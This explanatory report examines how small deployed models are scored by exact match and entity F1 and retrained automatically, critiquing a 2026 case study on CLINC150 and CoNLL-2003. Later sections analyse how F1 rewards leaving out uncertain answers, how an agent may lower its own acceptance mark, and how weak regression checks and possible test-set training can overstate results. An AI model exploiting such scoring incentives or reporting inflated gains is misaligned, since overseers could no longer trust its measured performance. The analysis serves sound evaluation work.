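# Automatic scoring of deployed models by exact match and entity F1, and its risks for retraining

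## How deployed models are scored automatically and how the scores drive retraining

Automatic scoring of a deployed language model uses a program, called an automatic judge, to mark each output right or wrong. Each pass or fail is called a verdict. The practice suits small models with one narrow job, because their answers are short enough for the judge to compare with a stored answer, called a reference label. Some teams then retrain the model on the outputs marked wrong, and no person has to look at any of the outputs during this process.

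In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) define small models as those with one to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their system, built at Fastino Labs, automates the retraining of such models. Companies use small models for jobs such as intent classification and named-entity recognition. Large general models can do the same work, but they often cost too much to run at scale and respond more slowly.

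### The two tasks and their public datasets

Intent classification means choosing, from a fixed list of actions, the one a user's request calls for. A banking assistant that receives "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" should output the label "transfer", and other software then carries out the transfer. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset built at the company Clinc and often used in this field. It holds 22,500 requests spread over 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fit none of the 150 intents.

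Crowd workers wrote these requests, most of them in response to a prompt for a particular intent, so the label was usually chosen before the request was written. Larson and colleagues found that some requests written for an intent matched none of the intents, and moved them to the out-of-scope part. Only about 69 per cent of the requests written to out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope. Sorting the requests took someone who knew all 150 intents well.

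Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and classifying what each one refers to. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrate it with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which U.N. is an organisation, Ekeus a person and Baghdad a location. Their dataset, CoNLL-2003, has an English part taken from 1996 Reuters news stories and a German part taken from a newspaper. It uses four entity types: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class for other names, including adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally. Annotators at the University of Antwerp marked the entities by hand. When one name contained another, they usually marked only the outer one. The English test set has 3,684 sentences and 5,648 entities.

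A request in CLINC150 has one right label, but a sentence in CoNLL-2003 can have any number of right answers, including none, and each answer consists of a span (the words that make up the name) and a type. The two tasks therefore have different scorers.

### Exact match and entity F1

Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to the reference label and 0 if it is not. In the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the whole method fits into one line of code: output == golden_answer. If a log holds N predictions and the judge gives each its 1 or 0, the average is

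accuracy = (number of predictions identical to their reference labels) / N.

The average exact-match score over a log is the same as accuracy. If 850 of 1,000 predictions are identical to their labels, both are 0.85. Larson and colleagues use accuracy for the 150 intents but report out-of-scope requests separately, which reveals a difference that a single average would hide. A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on in-scope requests but recognised only 40.3 per cent of out-of-scope ones.

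For entities, one counts three things. A true positive (TP) is a predicted entity that is also in the reference, a false positive (FP) is a predicted entity that is not, and a false negative (FN) is a reference entity that the model did not predict. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of reference entities that the model found:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

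recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Entity F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, that is, 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are (TP + FP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP, which add up to (2TP + FP + FN)/TP, so

entity F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by marking nearly every word as a name, which would raise recall but greatly reduce precision. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count an entity as correct only if its span and type both match the reference exactly.

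Suppose a model reads the sentence about Ekeus and returns four entities: U.N. as an organisation, Baghdad as a location, Ekeus as an organisation, and "official" as a miscellaneous name. Two of these exactly match the three reference entities, so there are two true positives. The other two predictions are false positives. The reference entity Ekeus, a person, is a false negative because the model gave the name the wrong type. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57.

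To sort sentences into passes and failures by entity F1, the team has to choose a pass mark. The Ekeus sentence, which scored 0.57, fails if the pass mark is 1 but passes if it is 0.5. Exact match needs no pass mark because its score is already a yes or a no.

There are good reasons to use these scorers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building tests for AI systems, describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It describes grading by a language model as flexible but more expensive and not deterministic, so the same output may pass one time and fail the next. Human grading is the standard of quality, but it is slow, and Anthropic's developer documentation advises teams to avoid it if possible.

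Repeatability matters for retraining because a team comparing a model before and after wants any difference in score to come from the model, not the grader. Anyone who doubts a verdict can also compare the prediction with the label and see why they did not match. The main weakness the guide lists is that code-based graders are brittle, meaning they reject valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. This does less harm in intent classification than elsewhere, since the model picks from a closed list and cannot phrase a right answer in its own way. Entity spans leave more room for valid answers that differ from the label.

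### Where the reference label comes from

Exact match and entity F1 both require a reference label. Benchmarks include these labels, but *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) points out that a production system handles millions of interactions that nobody has labelled. When a team scores its model "without human labels", the labels it uses were either created earlier or produced by a machine.

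Automatic scoring is simplest when people have already labelled the inputs. Atreja and colleagues served CLINC150 and CoNLL-2003 through their own platform as if the text were customer traffic, so every prediction already had a label to be scored against. This needs no new human work because crowd workers and annotators labelled the data years ago, but it cannot score new inputs. Sometimes people produce labels in the course of ordinary business. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the labels for the contract-review tests come from reviewers who had judged those contracts as part of their jobs.

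People can also correct the log afterwards. In the system of Atreja and colleagues, a reviewer's verdict overrides the automatic one. These verdicts are human labels in the full sense, but they cover only the records that someone opened.

A larger model's output can replace human labels entirely. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes a design in which a model of 70 billion parameters handles the traffic, and its logged responses are used both to train smaller candidate models and to score them. The company demonstrated the design on tool calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its arguments. A model of one billion parameters reached 98 per cent of the large model's accuracy without any human labelling, and even the customer queries were synthetic. But the score measures only agreement with the large model, so a small model that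 copies the large model's mistakes is marked correct.

Some teams therefore still have people label a small amount of data as a check. In another NVIDIA walkthrough, a large model sorts news headlines into thirteen classes, and its performance is measured on about 1,000 headlines labelled by people. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes a stricter check on a machine-learning system in the public sector. Three experts labelled the same sample of 200 records without seeing the machine's labels. Their majority answer was the standard for judging the machine, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Such a check estimates how often the machine's labels are wrong, but it doesn't correct the labels outside the sample.

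An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give verdicts, can also supply labels. Besides a pass or fail, it writes what the output should have been, and Atreja and colleagues store that corrected answer in the same field as a human reviewer's. People then don't have to label each record, though they write the judge's instructions and may calibrate it against their own verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues against relying on a language model for labels, but acknowledges doing so because there would otherwise have been no benchmark. Only 15 of the benchmark's 54 test directories have labels that originated with humans, and a model generated the rest, with human calibration.

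User behaviour takes a team the least effort to collect, because users provide it without being asked to label anything. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for NVIDIA's staff in which a router, effectively an intent classifier, sends each question to one of seven specialised components. The team recorded thumbs-down clicks, repeated questions and abandoned sessions. In three months it collected 495 thumbs-down ratings, roughly 2 per cent of the traffic if the usual 2,000 questions a week held throughout.

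A thumbs-down indicates dissatisfaction with the final answer but doesn't supply a reference label. When the team analysed the 495 cases, partly by hand, it traced only 26 to the router. In one, a question about vacation days in Canada was sent to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. A program that treated every thumbs-down as a routing error would have been wrong in the other 469 cases. The users who click are also unrepresentative, since people mostly give feedback when something has broken. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployment where the quality estimate was 34 per cent from raw feedback and 83 per cent after correction.

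### The retraining loop

Once a log has verdicts, a team can use it to improve the model. The loop below follows Atreja and colleagues, who give the most detail. The two NVIDIA systems have much the same stages.

1. Log. The serving system stores each input with the model's prediction. No verdict exists yet.

2. Score. The judge compares the prediction with the reference label and adds a verdict. Atreja and colleagues also store the judge's reasoning and settings. With a scorer such as exact match or F1, the "reasoning" is just the breakdown of the score, and the corrected answer is the reference label itself.

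3. Collect the failure set, the logged predictions marked wrong. Here the verdict alone determines what goes in. A language model acting as an agent then groups the failures by cause and sorts the groups into those that training can fix and those with an outside cause, such as an ambiguous input. It also writes new inputs of the same kind, to see whether the deployed model really has the weakness.

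4. Build the training data. Corrected failures make up 40 to 60 per cent. Another 25 to 35 per cent are hard negatives, inputs that look much like a failure but have a different right answer. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent repeat old training examples, so that the model does not lose what it knew. For classification and entity recognition the whole set typically has only 100 to 200 examples. The verdict has determined which records need correcting, and the reference label is the correction.

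5. Retrain. The agent starts again from the original base model and not from the last retrained version, which makes it easier to trace a new fault to the data. No verdict enters at this step.

6. Test. The new model runs on the failure set and on a regression set, a sample of predictions marked right earlier. The second set shows whether retraining has broken anything. Old verdicts determined which records are in each set, and new verdicts from the same judge determine how many failures count as fixed and how many passes as broken. The score also steers the next attempt: below 0.80 the agent rebuilds the data, between 0.80 and 0.95 it adjusts the training settings, and above that it adds two or three examples for each remaining pattern of failure.

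7. Deploy or roll back. By default the new model must score at least 0.96 on the failure set and break no more than two records in the regression set. Otherwise the agent tries again or returns to the best earlier version. The agent may lower the 0.96 if it concludes that training cannot fix the failures that remain.

The loop thus uses verdicts both to choose the training examples and to grade the retrained model. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's design for distilling a large model sets aside only 20 examples for evaluation, so one wrong verdict changes the score by five percentage points.

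The judge can mark a correct prediction wrong (a false failure) or a wrong prediction right (a false pass). Exact match makes no mistakes in the comparison itself, so any wrong verdict must come from the reference label or from a rule that is stricter than the task requires. One bad label can produce both kinds of error. If a request to move 100 dollars is mislabeled "balance", a model that correctly answers "transfer" fails, and a model that answers "balance" passes.

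The two errors affect retraining differently. The false failure enters the failure set, and its bad label enters the training data as a correction. If the retrained model learns to answer "balance", the test on the failure set counts this as a repair. The agent may still catch the error when it sorts the failures by cause, but that check is also automated.

The false pass never reaches the failure set, so nobody tries to fix it. But it may well be drawn into the regression set, where the judge records a regression if the new model gives the right answer. With a limit of two regressions, three such records are enough to reject a better model.

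## A case report: two deployments scored by exact match and entity F1

In April 2026 Atreja and colleagues reported two runs of their retraining loop, one on intent classification, scored by exact match, and one on named-entity recognition, scored by entity F1. After retraining, the intent classifier gave the right answer to 450 of the 453 requests it had previously got wrong, and entity F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.810. The paper gives enough of the underlying counts to check most of these figures.

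Both deployments began with GLiNER2, a compact model for extracting information from text (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, *GLiNER2*, 2025). It has 205 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. It can apply labels that a user supplies in plain words without training on the task. Used this way, it picked the right intent 83 per cent of the time on a dataset with 7 intents and 70 per cent of the time on one with 77. The "before" figures in both deployments come from a general model that had never trained on the task, so some of the gain is what any first round of training would bring.

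### From a judged log to an accepted model

The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It notes the size of each failure cluster and what the inputs have in common, then marks the cluster "fixable" or "external". External causes include ambiguous inputs, a badly designed prompt, and a mismatch between the model's label list and the judge's. The agent builds training data only from the fixable clusters.

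The agent writes new inputs to confirm a weakness, based on the suspected cause. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the agent writes requests that lie on the border between them. If long inputs seem to cause the errors, it takes short inputs that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails. The new inputs that produce errors go into the training data.

The mix of training data depends on the type of error. A model that misses things gets more corrected examples, and a model that reports things that are not there gets more hard negatives. Every difficult corrected example comes with a hard negative. No label may appear more than three times as often as another. No single name may appear more than two or three times, because the model could otherwise memorise it. Neither deployed model had old task examples to repeat, so under the system's rules the share for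 those examples goes to corrected examples.

Atreja and colleagues express the limit of two regressions as a count because even one systematic regression deserves investigation, and a percentage would permit more regressions on a larger set. Their wording varies, though, and elsewhere in the paper the agent rejects a model at two regressions. In later rounds, the new model must also stay within the limit on the previous round's evaluation set.

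### Intent classification: 453 failures

The intent log held 2,999 requests covering 30 of the 150 intents in CLINC150. Exact match passed 2,546 of them, or 84.9 per cent, and failed 453. The agent sorted the failures by correct and predicted label, and a few confusions stood out.

| Reference label | Model's answer | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| flight status | time | 39 |
| change user name | what can I ask you | 39 |
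| change language | translate | 25 |
| translate | change language | 25 |
| rollover 401k | transfer | 23 |
| replacement card duration | time | 23 |
| maybe | fun fact | 17 |

These seven confusions make up 191 of the 453 failures, or 42 per cent, and they have different causes. "Translate" and "change language" overlap in meaning. Questions about flights and replacement cards often begin with "how long", which the model took as a sign of the intent "time". "I have no clue" belongs to "maybe" in CLINC150, but the model treated it as a search for knowledge and answered "fun fact". None of this is visible in the accuracy of 84.9 per cent. By sorting the failures by error type, the agent found which pairs of intents needed contrasting examples, and this was the most useful thing it did with the verdicts.

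The agent built a training set of 1,254 examples, at least six times its usual size for classification. It then trained two candidates, one with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, and one with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The LoRA version reached 99.3 per cent on a quick test of 150 examples, but the agent preferred the fully fine-tuned version because it considered it slightly more stable. The fully fine-tuned model fixed 450 of the 453 failures and broke one of 198 predictions in the regression set. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

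Three failures remained. One had a wrong reference label, one was a leave request phrased as a general question, and one was on the border between "what can I ask you" and "definition". The agent added 17 examples aimed at the two correctly labelled failures and retrained. The score fell to 98.5 per cent, so the agent went back to the earlier version.

The figure of 98.5 per cent could mean 446 of 453 failures or 195 of 198 regression records, and Atreja and colleagues do not state which. They compare it with 99.3 per cent, which suggests that they mean the failure set and that the new version lost four repairs. A difference that small could come from chance variation between training runs. Returning to the old version was still the right decision, since the new one had no measured advantage and the old one was ready to use.

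### What the 99.3 per cent measures

The paper's abstract describes the result as a rise from 84.9 to 99.3 per cent, but the two percentages cover different sets of requests. The first covers all 2,999 requests, while the second covers only the 453 that the old model got wrong, on which it scored zero by definition. Pioneer, Fastino's platform for training and serving models, repeats both figures in a post about the research. Its launch announcement also advertises 99.3 per cent accuracy on intent classification as a result of models trained on the platform, without mentioning the failure set.

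An estimate for the whole log has to combine the repaired failures with the share of earlier passes that survived:

450 + (197/198 × 2,546) ≈ 2,983 correct

2,983 / 2,999 ≈ 99.5 per cent.

The mixed denominators therefore did not inflate the result. A more serious problem is that the model may have trained on the requests later used to test it. Atreja and colleagues use the entire failure set for evaluation, and they also describe corrected failures as training data. One passage in their methods suggests that the training and test data were separate, since it says that for a model with no earlier task training, the agent uses the logs only to identify patterns and builds the data from scratch. But they describe the 1,254 examples in this deployment as a combination of corrected failures and hard negatives. At the system's minimum share of 40 per cent, about 500 of these would be corrected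 failures, enough to include all 453 failures.

If those failures were in the training data, the 99.3 per cent mostly shows that the model can repeat answers it has been taught. The regression set contains only requests that the untrained model could already handle. Neither set measures accuracy on new requests of ordinary difficulty.

A better test was probably available. Larson and colleagues split the data for each intent into 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests. Thirty intents have 3,000 training requests, one more than the log contained, so the log probably came from the training part, which would have left 900 test requests unused. Larson and colleagues also kept all of a crowd worker's requests for the intents in the same part, so that a model could not score better on the test by having learned that worker's phrasing. A test on the training log lacks this protection.

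High accuracy on new requests is still plausible, but the deployment did not measure it. The BERT classifier that reached 96.9 per cent was trained on only 100 requests per intent and had to choose among all 150 intents. Choosing among 30 should be easier, although that depends on which 30.

### How much damage the regression check can miss

A limit of two regressions sounds strict, but the regression set contained only 198 of the 2,546 earlier passes. Suppose retraining breaks a share p of all earlier passes, scattered at random. The chance that at most two of them turn up in the sample is

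P(accept) = (1 − p)^198 + 198p(1 − p)^197 + 19,503p²(1 − p)^196.

The three terms are the chances of finding zero, one and two broken predictions. At p = 0.01 they are 0.137, 0.273 and 0.272, so the model passes the check 68 per cent of the time.

| Share of earlier passes broken | Number broken out of 2,546 | Chance of acceptance, limit of two | Chance of acceptance, limit of one |
|---|---|---|---|
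| 0.5% | 13 | 92% | 74% |
| 1% | 25 | 68% | 41% |
| 2% | 51 | 24% | 9% |
| 3% | 76 | 6% | 2% |

The last column applies if the agent rejects a model at two regressions, as described in one passage of the paper. On either reading of the rule, the check will usually catch a loss of 3 per cent and often miss a loss of 1 per cent. The one observed regression is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true regression rate of up to about 2.8 per cent. That rate would mean about 70 broken requests and an overall accuracy of about 97.5 per cent, even if every repair in the failure set was genuine.

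The check detects damage more easily when it is concentrated in a few intents than when it is spread across many. Atreja and colleagues spread the sample across the labels, which gives six or seven requests per intent. If retraining destroyed an intent completely, nearly all of its sampled requests would fail and the agent would reject the model.

The team had little reason to sample. Zaratiana and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per text for GLiNER2 on an ordinary processor with 50 labels. At that speed, running all 2,546 earlier passes would take less than nine minutes, and scoring them by exact match would add almost no time. The team would then need a different limit, because two regressions are 1 per cent of 198 predictions but only 0.08 per cent of 2,546.

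This matters more when the loop runs repeatedly. Atreja and colleagues compare their safeguards to a ratchet and expect performance never to fall from one accepted update to the next. But an update that breaks 1 per cent of earlier passes has a two-in-three chance of being accepted under the limit of two, and several such updates could follow one another. The lost predictions may show up in later logs, but only after users have received the wrong answers.

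### A label that no training should satisfy

One of the three remaining failures had a wrong reference label. CLINC150 assigns the request "tell me about today weather" to "replacement card duration", so a model can pass exact match here only by classifying a question about the weather as one about how long a bank card takes to arrive. The agent recognised the error and did not try to train the model to reproduce it.

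The agent deserves credit for finding the error, but it did so among only three leftover cases. The system's criteria require every record in the failure set to show confirmed incorrect behaviour, so the earlier confirmation had missed this error. If the retrained model had learned the bad label, the request would have been counted among the 450 successes, where Atreja and colleagues report no search for wrong labels.

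Their adjusted result is one-sided in the same way. They remove the weather request from the total and report 450 of 452, or 99.6 per cent, which corrects for a label error that counted against the model but not for any that counted in its favour. One bad label among the three remaining mismatches also doesn't show how common bad labels are in the whole log, because a model that has learned a task well tends to disagree with exactly the labels that are wrong.

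### Entity recognition: too many names

Of the 3,020 CoNLL-2003 sentences in the entity log, 280 (9.3 per cent) passed. The agent's first database queries found 11,367 false positives and 1,890 false negatives, or about six to one. The model predicted entities in sentences whose reference had none, and it assigned several types to the same span.

Precision and recall follow from these counts if entity F1 was computed from totals pooled over all sentences. Setting 2TP / (2TP + 11,367 + 1,890) equal to 0.345 gives about 3,490 true positives, and so

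precision ≈ 3,490 / (3,490 + 11,367) ≈ 0.235

recall ≈ 3,490 / (3,490 + 1,890) ≈ 0.65.

On these figures, the model returned nearly five entities per sentence, while the reference had about 1.8. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's counts for the three English parts of the dataset give 1.5 to 1.7 entities per sentence, so the assumption of pooled totals is roughly right.

The starting score was poor even for an untrained model. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's simple baseline, which recognised only names that always had the same type in the training data, scored 0.596 on the English test set. In *GLiNER*, Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023) obtained 0.646 on CoNLL-2003 with the large version of GLiNER2's predecessor, without training it on the dataset. The gap was smaller on five other subject areas, where GLiNER2 averaged 0.590 and a medium-sized predecessor averaged 0.615.

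Some of the false positives may therefore have come from how the deployment selected its answers. The predecessor gives every combination of span and type a probability and discards those at or below 0.5. For datasets without overlapping entities, it then takes the most probable span first and rejects any other that overlaps it, so no span can have two types. GLiNER2 also supports overlapping spans, but CoNLL-2003 assumes that entities do not overlap. If the deployment allowed overlaps, a model that labelled "Baghdad" as both a location and an organisation would get one true positive and one false positive. Keeping only the more probable type would remove the duplicate without retraining, but Atreja and colleagues do not report trying this.

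Based on its diagnosis, the agent built training sets with many entity-free passages and near misses, to teach the model when not to report a name. Repeated server errors made the first LoRA model unusable, so the agent switched to full fine-tuning on the same data. It also tried a larger version of GLiNER2 and a range of probability thresholds. The larger model with a threshold of 0.99 performed best, raising F1 to 0.810 and reducing the number of failed sentences from 2,740 to 821.

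The threshold cannot explain all of that gain. Raising it only removes predictions, so the original model's recall could not have risen above 0.65. Even if a higher threshold had removed every false positive and kept every true positive, F1 would have been 2 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.65) = 0.79. An F1 of 0.810 requires a recall of at least 0.68, even with perfect precision. If both scores come from the same sentences, the new model did not achieve its precision by finding fewer of the real names.

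Atreja and colleagues give no separate results for the training data, the larger model and the threshold, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. They also don't mention using separate data to choose the threshold. A threshold tuned on one log may be too strict for text on which the model is less confident, and it would then discard real names.

The final model also missed the default acceptance mark of 0.96, with an F1 of 0.810 and 70 per cent of the failure set repaired. The agent may lower that mark, but the paper reports neither a revised mark for this run nor a count of regressions. If the 821 failures all come from the original failure set, between 64 and 73 per cent of the whole log now passes, depending on how many of the 280 earlier passes still pass. Twelve of the sixteen systems in the 2003 competition scored above 0.810 on the official English test set. Zaratiana and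 colleagues reached 0.926 with the large predecessor after training it on CoNLL-2003 and 19 other datasets. Those scores come from different test sentences, but they suggest that models of this kind can do much better than the repaired model did.

### How many of the false positives were false?

Atreja and colleagues do not report checking the 11,367 false positives by hand. Some may be ordinary words mistaken for names, but others may be real names that the annotators overlooked, or names inside longer names, which CoNLL-2003 usually leaves unmarked. If a customer wants the inner names, these predictions may be useful.

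Most of the 11,367 were probably still real errors. If even a tenth of them were names the annotators had missed, the annotators would have overlooked about 1,140 names while marking 5,380, a miss rate of 17 per cent. Missed names alone could not have produced a ratio of six to one, so the diagnosis of over-prediction still holds.

Label errors matter more after retraining. If precision and recall are about equal at an F1 of 0.810, roughly 1,000 false positives would remain, and 100 names missing from the labels would make up a tenth of them. The agent examined each of the three remaining intent failures, but the paper has no similar account of the 821 remaining sentences.

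Names that annotators overlook can also damage the training data. If they miss the only name in a sentence, the reference marks the sentence as entity-free, and an agent looking for hard negatives may use it to train the model to ignore that name. Ignoring the name then raises entity F1, because tagging it would count as a false positive. A training set built mainly to suppress false positives is especially vulnerable to this error.

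With little effort, people could have checked 200 randomly drawn false positives and estimated the share that were real errors to within about seven percentage points. Atreja and colleagues have released only edited summaries of the runs, not the two logs. The base model and the dataset are public, though, so an outside team could rebuild something close to the entity log and check it.

### Benchmark logs and live traffic

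The paper is inconsistent about how the predictions were scored. Its account of the experiments names exact match and entity F1, but its benchmark description and appendix refer to verdicts from an LLM judge, with human overrides where available. The methods section adds a possible third scorer, an F1 over single words, which would give partial credit for an incomplete name.

In the intent log, exact match passed 2,546 of 2,999 requests, and the failure set contains exactly the other 453, so exact match very likely decided which requests failed. If an LLM judge also ran, it did not change the totals. The entity log is less clear, because Atreja and colleagues do not state what F1 a sentence needed to pass. The counts of false positives and false negatives must come from a comparison with reference entities, but the pass or fail for each sentence could have come from either that comparison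 or an LLM judge.

Both logs consist of labelled benchmark text, not customer requests. They lack the artificial noise added in the other production tests, and the paper describes their conditions as authentic. But if the intent log came from the training requests for 30 intents, it contained none of the out-of-scope requests that real users send. The experiment shows that the loop can repair a model when every record has a good label, but it did not test the loop on live traffic, which arrives without labels.

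Fastino's commercial service uses other signals. Pioneer's launch announcement describes retraining on verdicts from LLM judges and humans. According to Pioneer's guide *Adaptive Inference*, the service selects requests that are ambiguous or that the model handles with low confidence, and adds any corrections customers submit. It then generates more labelled examples, trains a new version and tests it on a held-out dataset, a safeguard the intent experiment apparently lacked. In this version of the guide, the customer decides whether to deploy the new model, but in another the service deploys it automatically if it scores better.

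Selection by low confidence would miss some of the errors in the entity log. A best threshold of 0.99 suggests that many wrong entities had high probabilities, and a system that looks for hesitant predictions would pass over them. Atreja and colleagues are aware of the problem and adjust the model's confidence in each label by its past accuracy:

adjusted confidence = w × past accuracy + (1 − w) × raw confidence,

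where w is a weight between 0 and 1. But past accuracy itself comes from earlier verdicts. If a judge has wrongly passed many predictions of a label, the adjustment will make the system too trusting of that label, and people will review fewer of its predictions.

The system also copies human corrections to unlabelled records with similar wording. It measures similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. This saves labour, but it can also spread mistaken corrections or apply correct ones to similar records that need a different label. In the intent log, questions about flights, replacement cards and the time were worded similarly but needed different labels.

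## What the two scores count and what they leave out

Exact match and entity F1 reduce every prediction to a few counts. Two errors that change the counts in the same way get the same score, however different their effects on the user. Entity F1 can score a useful answer lower than no answer. This is tolerable for a researcher comparing models, but a team that retrains on the scores introduces the distortion into its training data.

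### Exact match on intents

Exact match counts every error the same. In the intent log of Atreja and colleagues, the model lost one point for answering "translate" instead of "change language", and one point for answering "fun fact" to "I have no clue", a much stranger mistake. The two errors may need different repairs. A team might fix the first without any training, by merging the two intents or defining them more clearly.

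Some requests also have two right answers. "Move 100 dollars to my checking and tell me what's left" calls for both "transfer" and "balance", but a dataset with one label per request can record only one. A model that returns the other is marked wrong, and retraining on that failure teaches it an arbitrary preference. Listing the acceptable labels for each request would solve the problem, but someone would have to write those lists.

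When a generative model writes the label itself, exact match can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. The model may write "Transfer." or "The intent is transfer", and exact match rejects both. GLiNER2 avoids this problem because it picks from a list of permitted labels. Atreja and colleagues describe an extreme case on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. An untrained Llama model with three billion parameters scored 5.3 per cent, far below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. It continued the text or wrote new questions instead of choosing an option. Teaching it the format raised the score to 61.3 per cent, so the original score was a poor measure of its knowledge of science.

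A few lines of code that strip punctuation and ignore capital letters before scoring will remove the simplest of these failures. Without this step, a team may use training examples on a problem that needs no training. But if the software that receives the label accepts only the exact string, a badly formatted label is a real failure, and the team should either clean the output in the live system too or keep the strict score.

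The average over all requests can hide the complete failure of a rare intent. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 20, or 2 per cent, report a stolen card. The model gets all 20 wrong and everything else right:

accuracy = 980 / 1,000 = 98 per cent.

Suppose 2 per cent of requests report a stolen card, and a model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 98 per cent, although no customer with a stolen card gets help. Averaging accuracy over intents instead of requests reveals the problem only if there are few intents. The average is 90 per cent with ten intents, but 99.3 per cent with 150, which is higher than the plain accuracy. Only a separate score for each intent reliably shows the problem, and it needs enough requests per intent. A random test of 150 requests would contain three reports of stolen cards on average, and about one such test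 in twenty would contain none. CLINC150 has the same number of requests for every intent, so the deployment built on it could not show how the retraining loop treats rare intents.

### Why entity F1 can reward silence

In *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, a guest post on a blog for language researchers, Manning (2006) listed the possible outcomes when a program looks for entities in a text. The program can label an entity correctly. It can also miss one, which adds a false negative, or label something that isn't an entity, which adds a false positive. If it finds an entity but gives it the wrong type, the wrong boundaries, or both, this usually counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative, as when Ekeus is labelled as an organisation.

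Take a sentence with two entities. If the model gets one right and the other slightly wrong at the boundary, there is one true positive, one false positive and one false negative:

F1 = 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50.

If the model leaves the second entity out altogether, the false positive disappears:

F1 = 2 / (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67.

The model scores higher for returning less. A single mistake can also count as more than two errors. In one of Manning's examples, a program splits the company name "Smith and Newcomb and Co." into two people and a company, which adds three false positives and one false negative.

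Giving recall more weight than precision, as in the F2 score, does not solve this. F2 is still lower for the near miss (0.50) than for the omission (0.56). Manning notes that any measure that combines precision and recall and increases with both has the same problem.

The formula also shows how unsure a model has to be before silence pays. Let M be the number of predicted entities and G the number in the reference, so that F1 = 2TP / (M + G). One more prediction adds 1 to M and, with probability p, adds 1 to TP. On a large log, the prediction raises the expected score only if

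2(TP + p) / (M + G + 1) > 2TP / (M + G),

which simplifies to p > F1 / 2. At an F1 of 0.90, a model should therefore leave out any entity that has less than a 45 per cent chance of being exactly right. Suppose it is certain that a passage contains a person's name but hesitates between three possible boundaries, with chances of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The best policy for F1 is to report no name, although most users would prefer any of the three.

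The model in the entity deployment of Atreja and colleagues was very overconfident. By the same rule, the best threshold at an F1 of 0.810 would have been about 0.4 if the model's probabilities had been accurate, but it was 0.99.

Manning counted the errors of his own program on the development part of the English CoNLL-2003 data:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct entity | 4,792 |
| Missed entity | 118 |
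| Invented entity | 120 |
| Wrong type | 472 |
| Wrong boundary | 102 |
| Wrong type and boundary | 75 |

Near misses made up 649 of the 887 errors, or 73 per cent. If each counted as exactly two errors in the score, F1 was about 0.862. If the program had output nothing in those 649 places, F1 would have been about 0.915, five points higher, even though the output would have contained less information. No real program could pick out exactly those places, so five points is an upper limit on this gain.

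These counts come from a 2006 program, and other models have other weaknesses. If each false negative pairs with one wrong prediction, near misses account for at most 1,890 of the 11,367 false positives in Atreja and colleagues' entity log. The other 9,477 were invented entities or duplicates, so the double penalty was not the main reason for the low starting score. The penalty probably matters more after retraining, once most of the invented entities are gone.

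Manning argues that in almost any task a near miss is better than a miss, and that some near misses are matters of judgement. In "the Leeds stadium", Leeds could be the city or the football club. Replies to his post raised two fair objections. Hal Daumé, who ran the blog, pointed out that near misses differ in value: for a gene name, finding only the word "human" is much worse than finding only "gene". An anonymous commenter added that partial answers help only if the software that receives them can correct them. A name with the wrong type is still very useful to a program that hides names in medical records, since the program can hide it anyway. Half a name may be useless to a program that looks up customers by their full name.

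Manning called measures like F1 "pretty okay" as long as nobody optimises a system for them, and he did not conclude that a decade of research scored by F1 was worthless. When people build models for other reasons and use F1 only to compare them, its flaws have little effect on how the models behave.

Retraining on the score removes that protection. Atreja and colleagues' agent uses the score to choose the training data, the model and the threshold. Raising the threshold is the most direct way to exploit the formula, because the model then gives no answer wherever it is unsure. In their entity run, however, recall apparently did not fall, so the incentive did not make the model leave out more entities overall. A team can check for this effect by counting misses and near misses separately before and after retraining. If near misses fall and misses rise by a similar number, the model may have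 learned to leave out uncertain answers.

### Choices inside the scorer

Two programs that both report entity F1 can give different numbers for the same predictions. One reason is that many models label words, not entities. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks each later word, and O marks a word outside any entity. A model that predicts each label independently can produce an I with no B before it, and programs differ in whether they count that I as the start of an entity.

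Suppose that, in the name "Charity Jones", a model labels "Charity" as O and "Jones" as the continuation of a person. The standard CoNLL scorer treats "Jones" as a complete name, which gives one false positive and one false negative. A scorer that discards malformed sequences like this one records only the false negative. Discarding therefore tends to give a higher F1, for the same reason that predicting no entity scores better than predicting one with the wrong boundaries.

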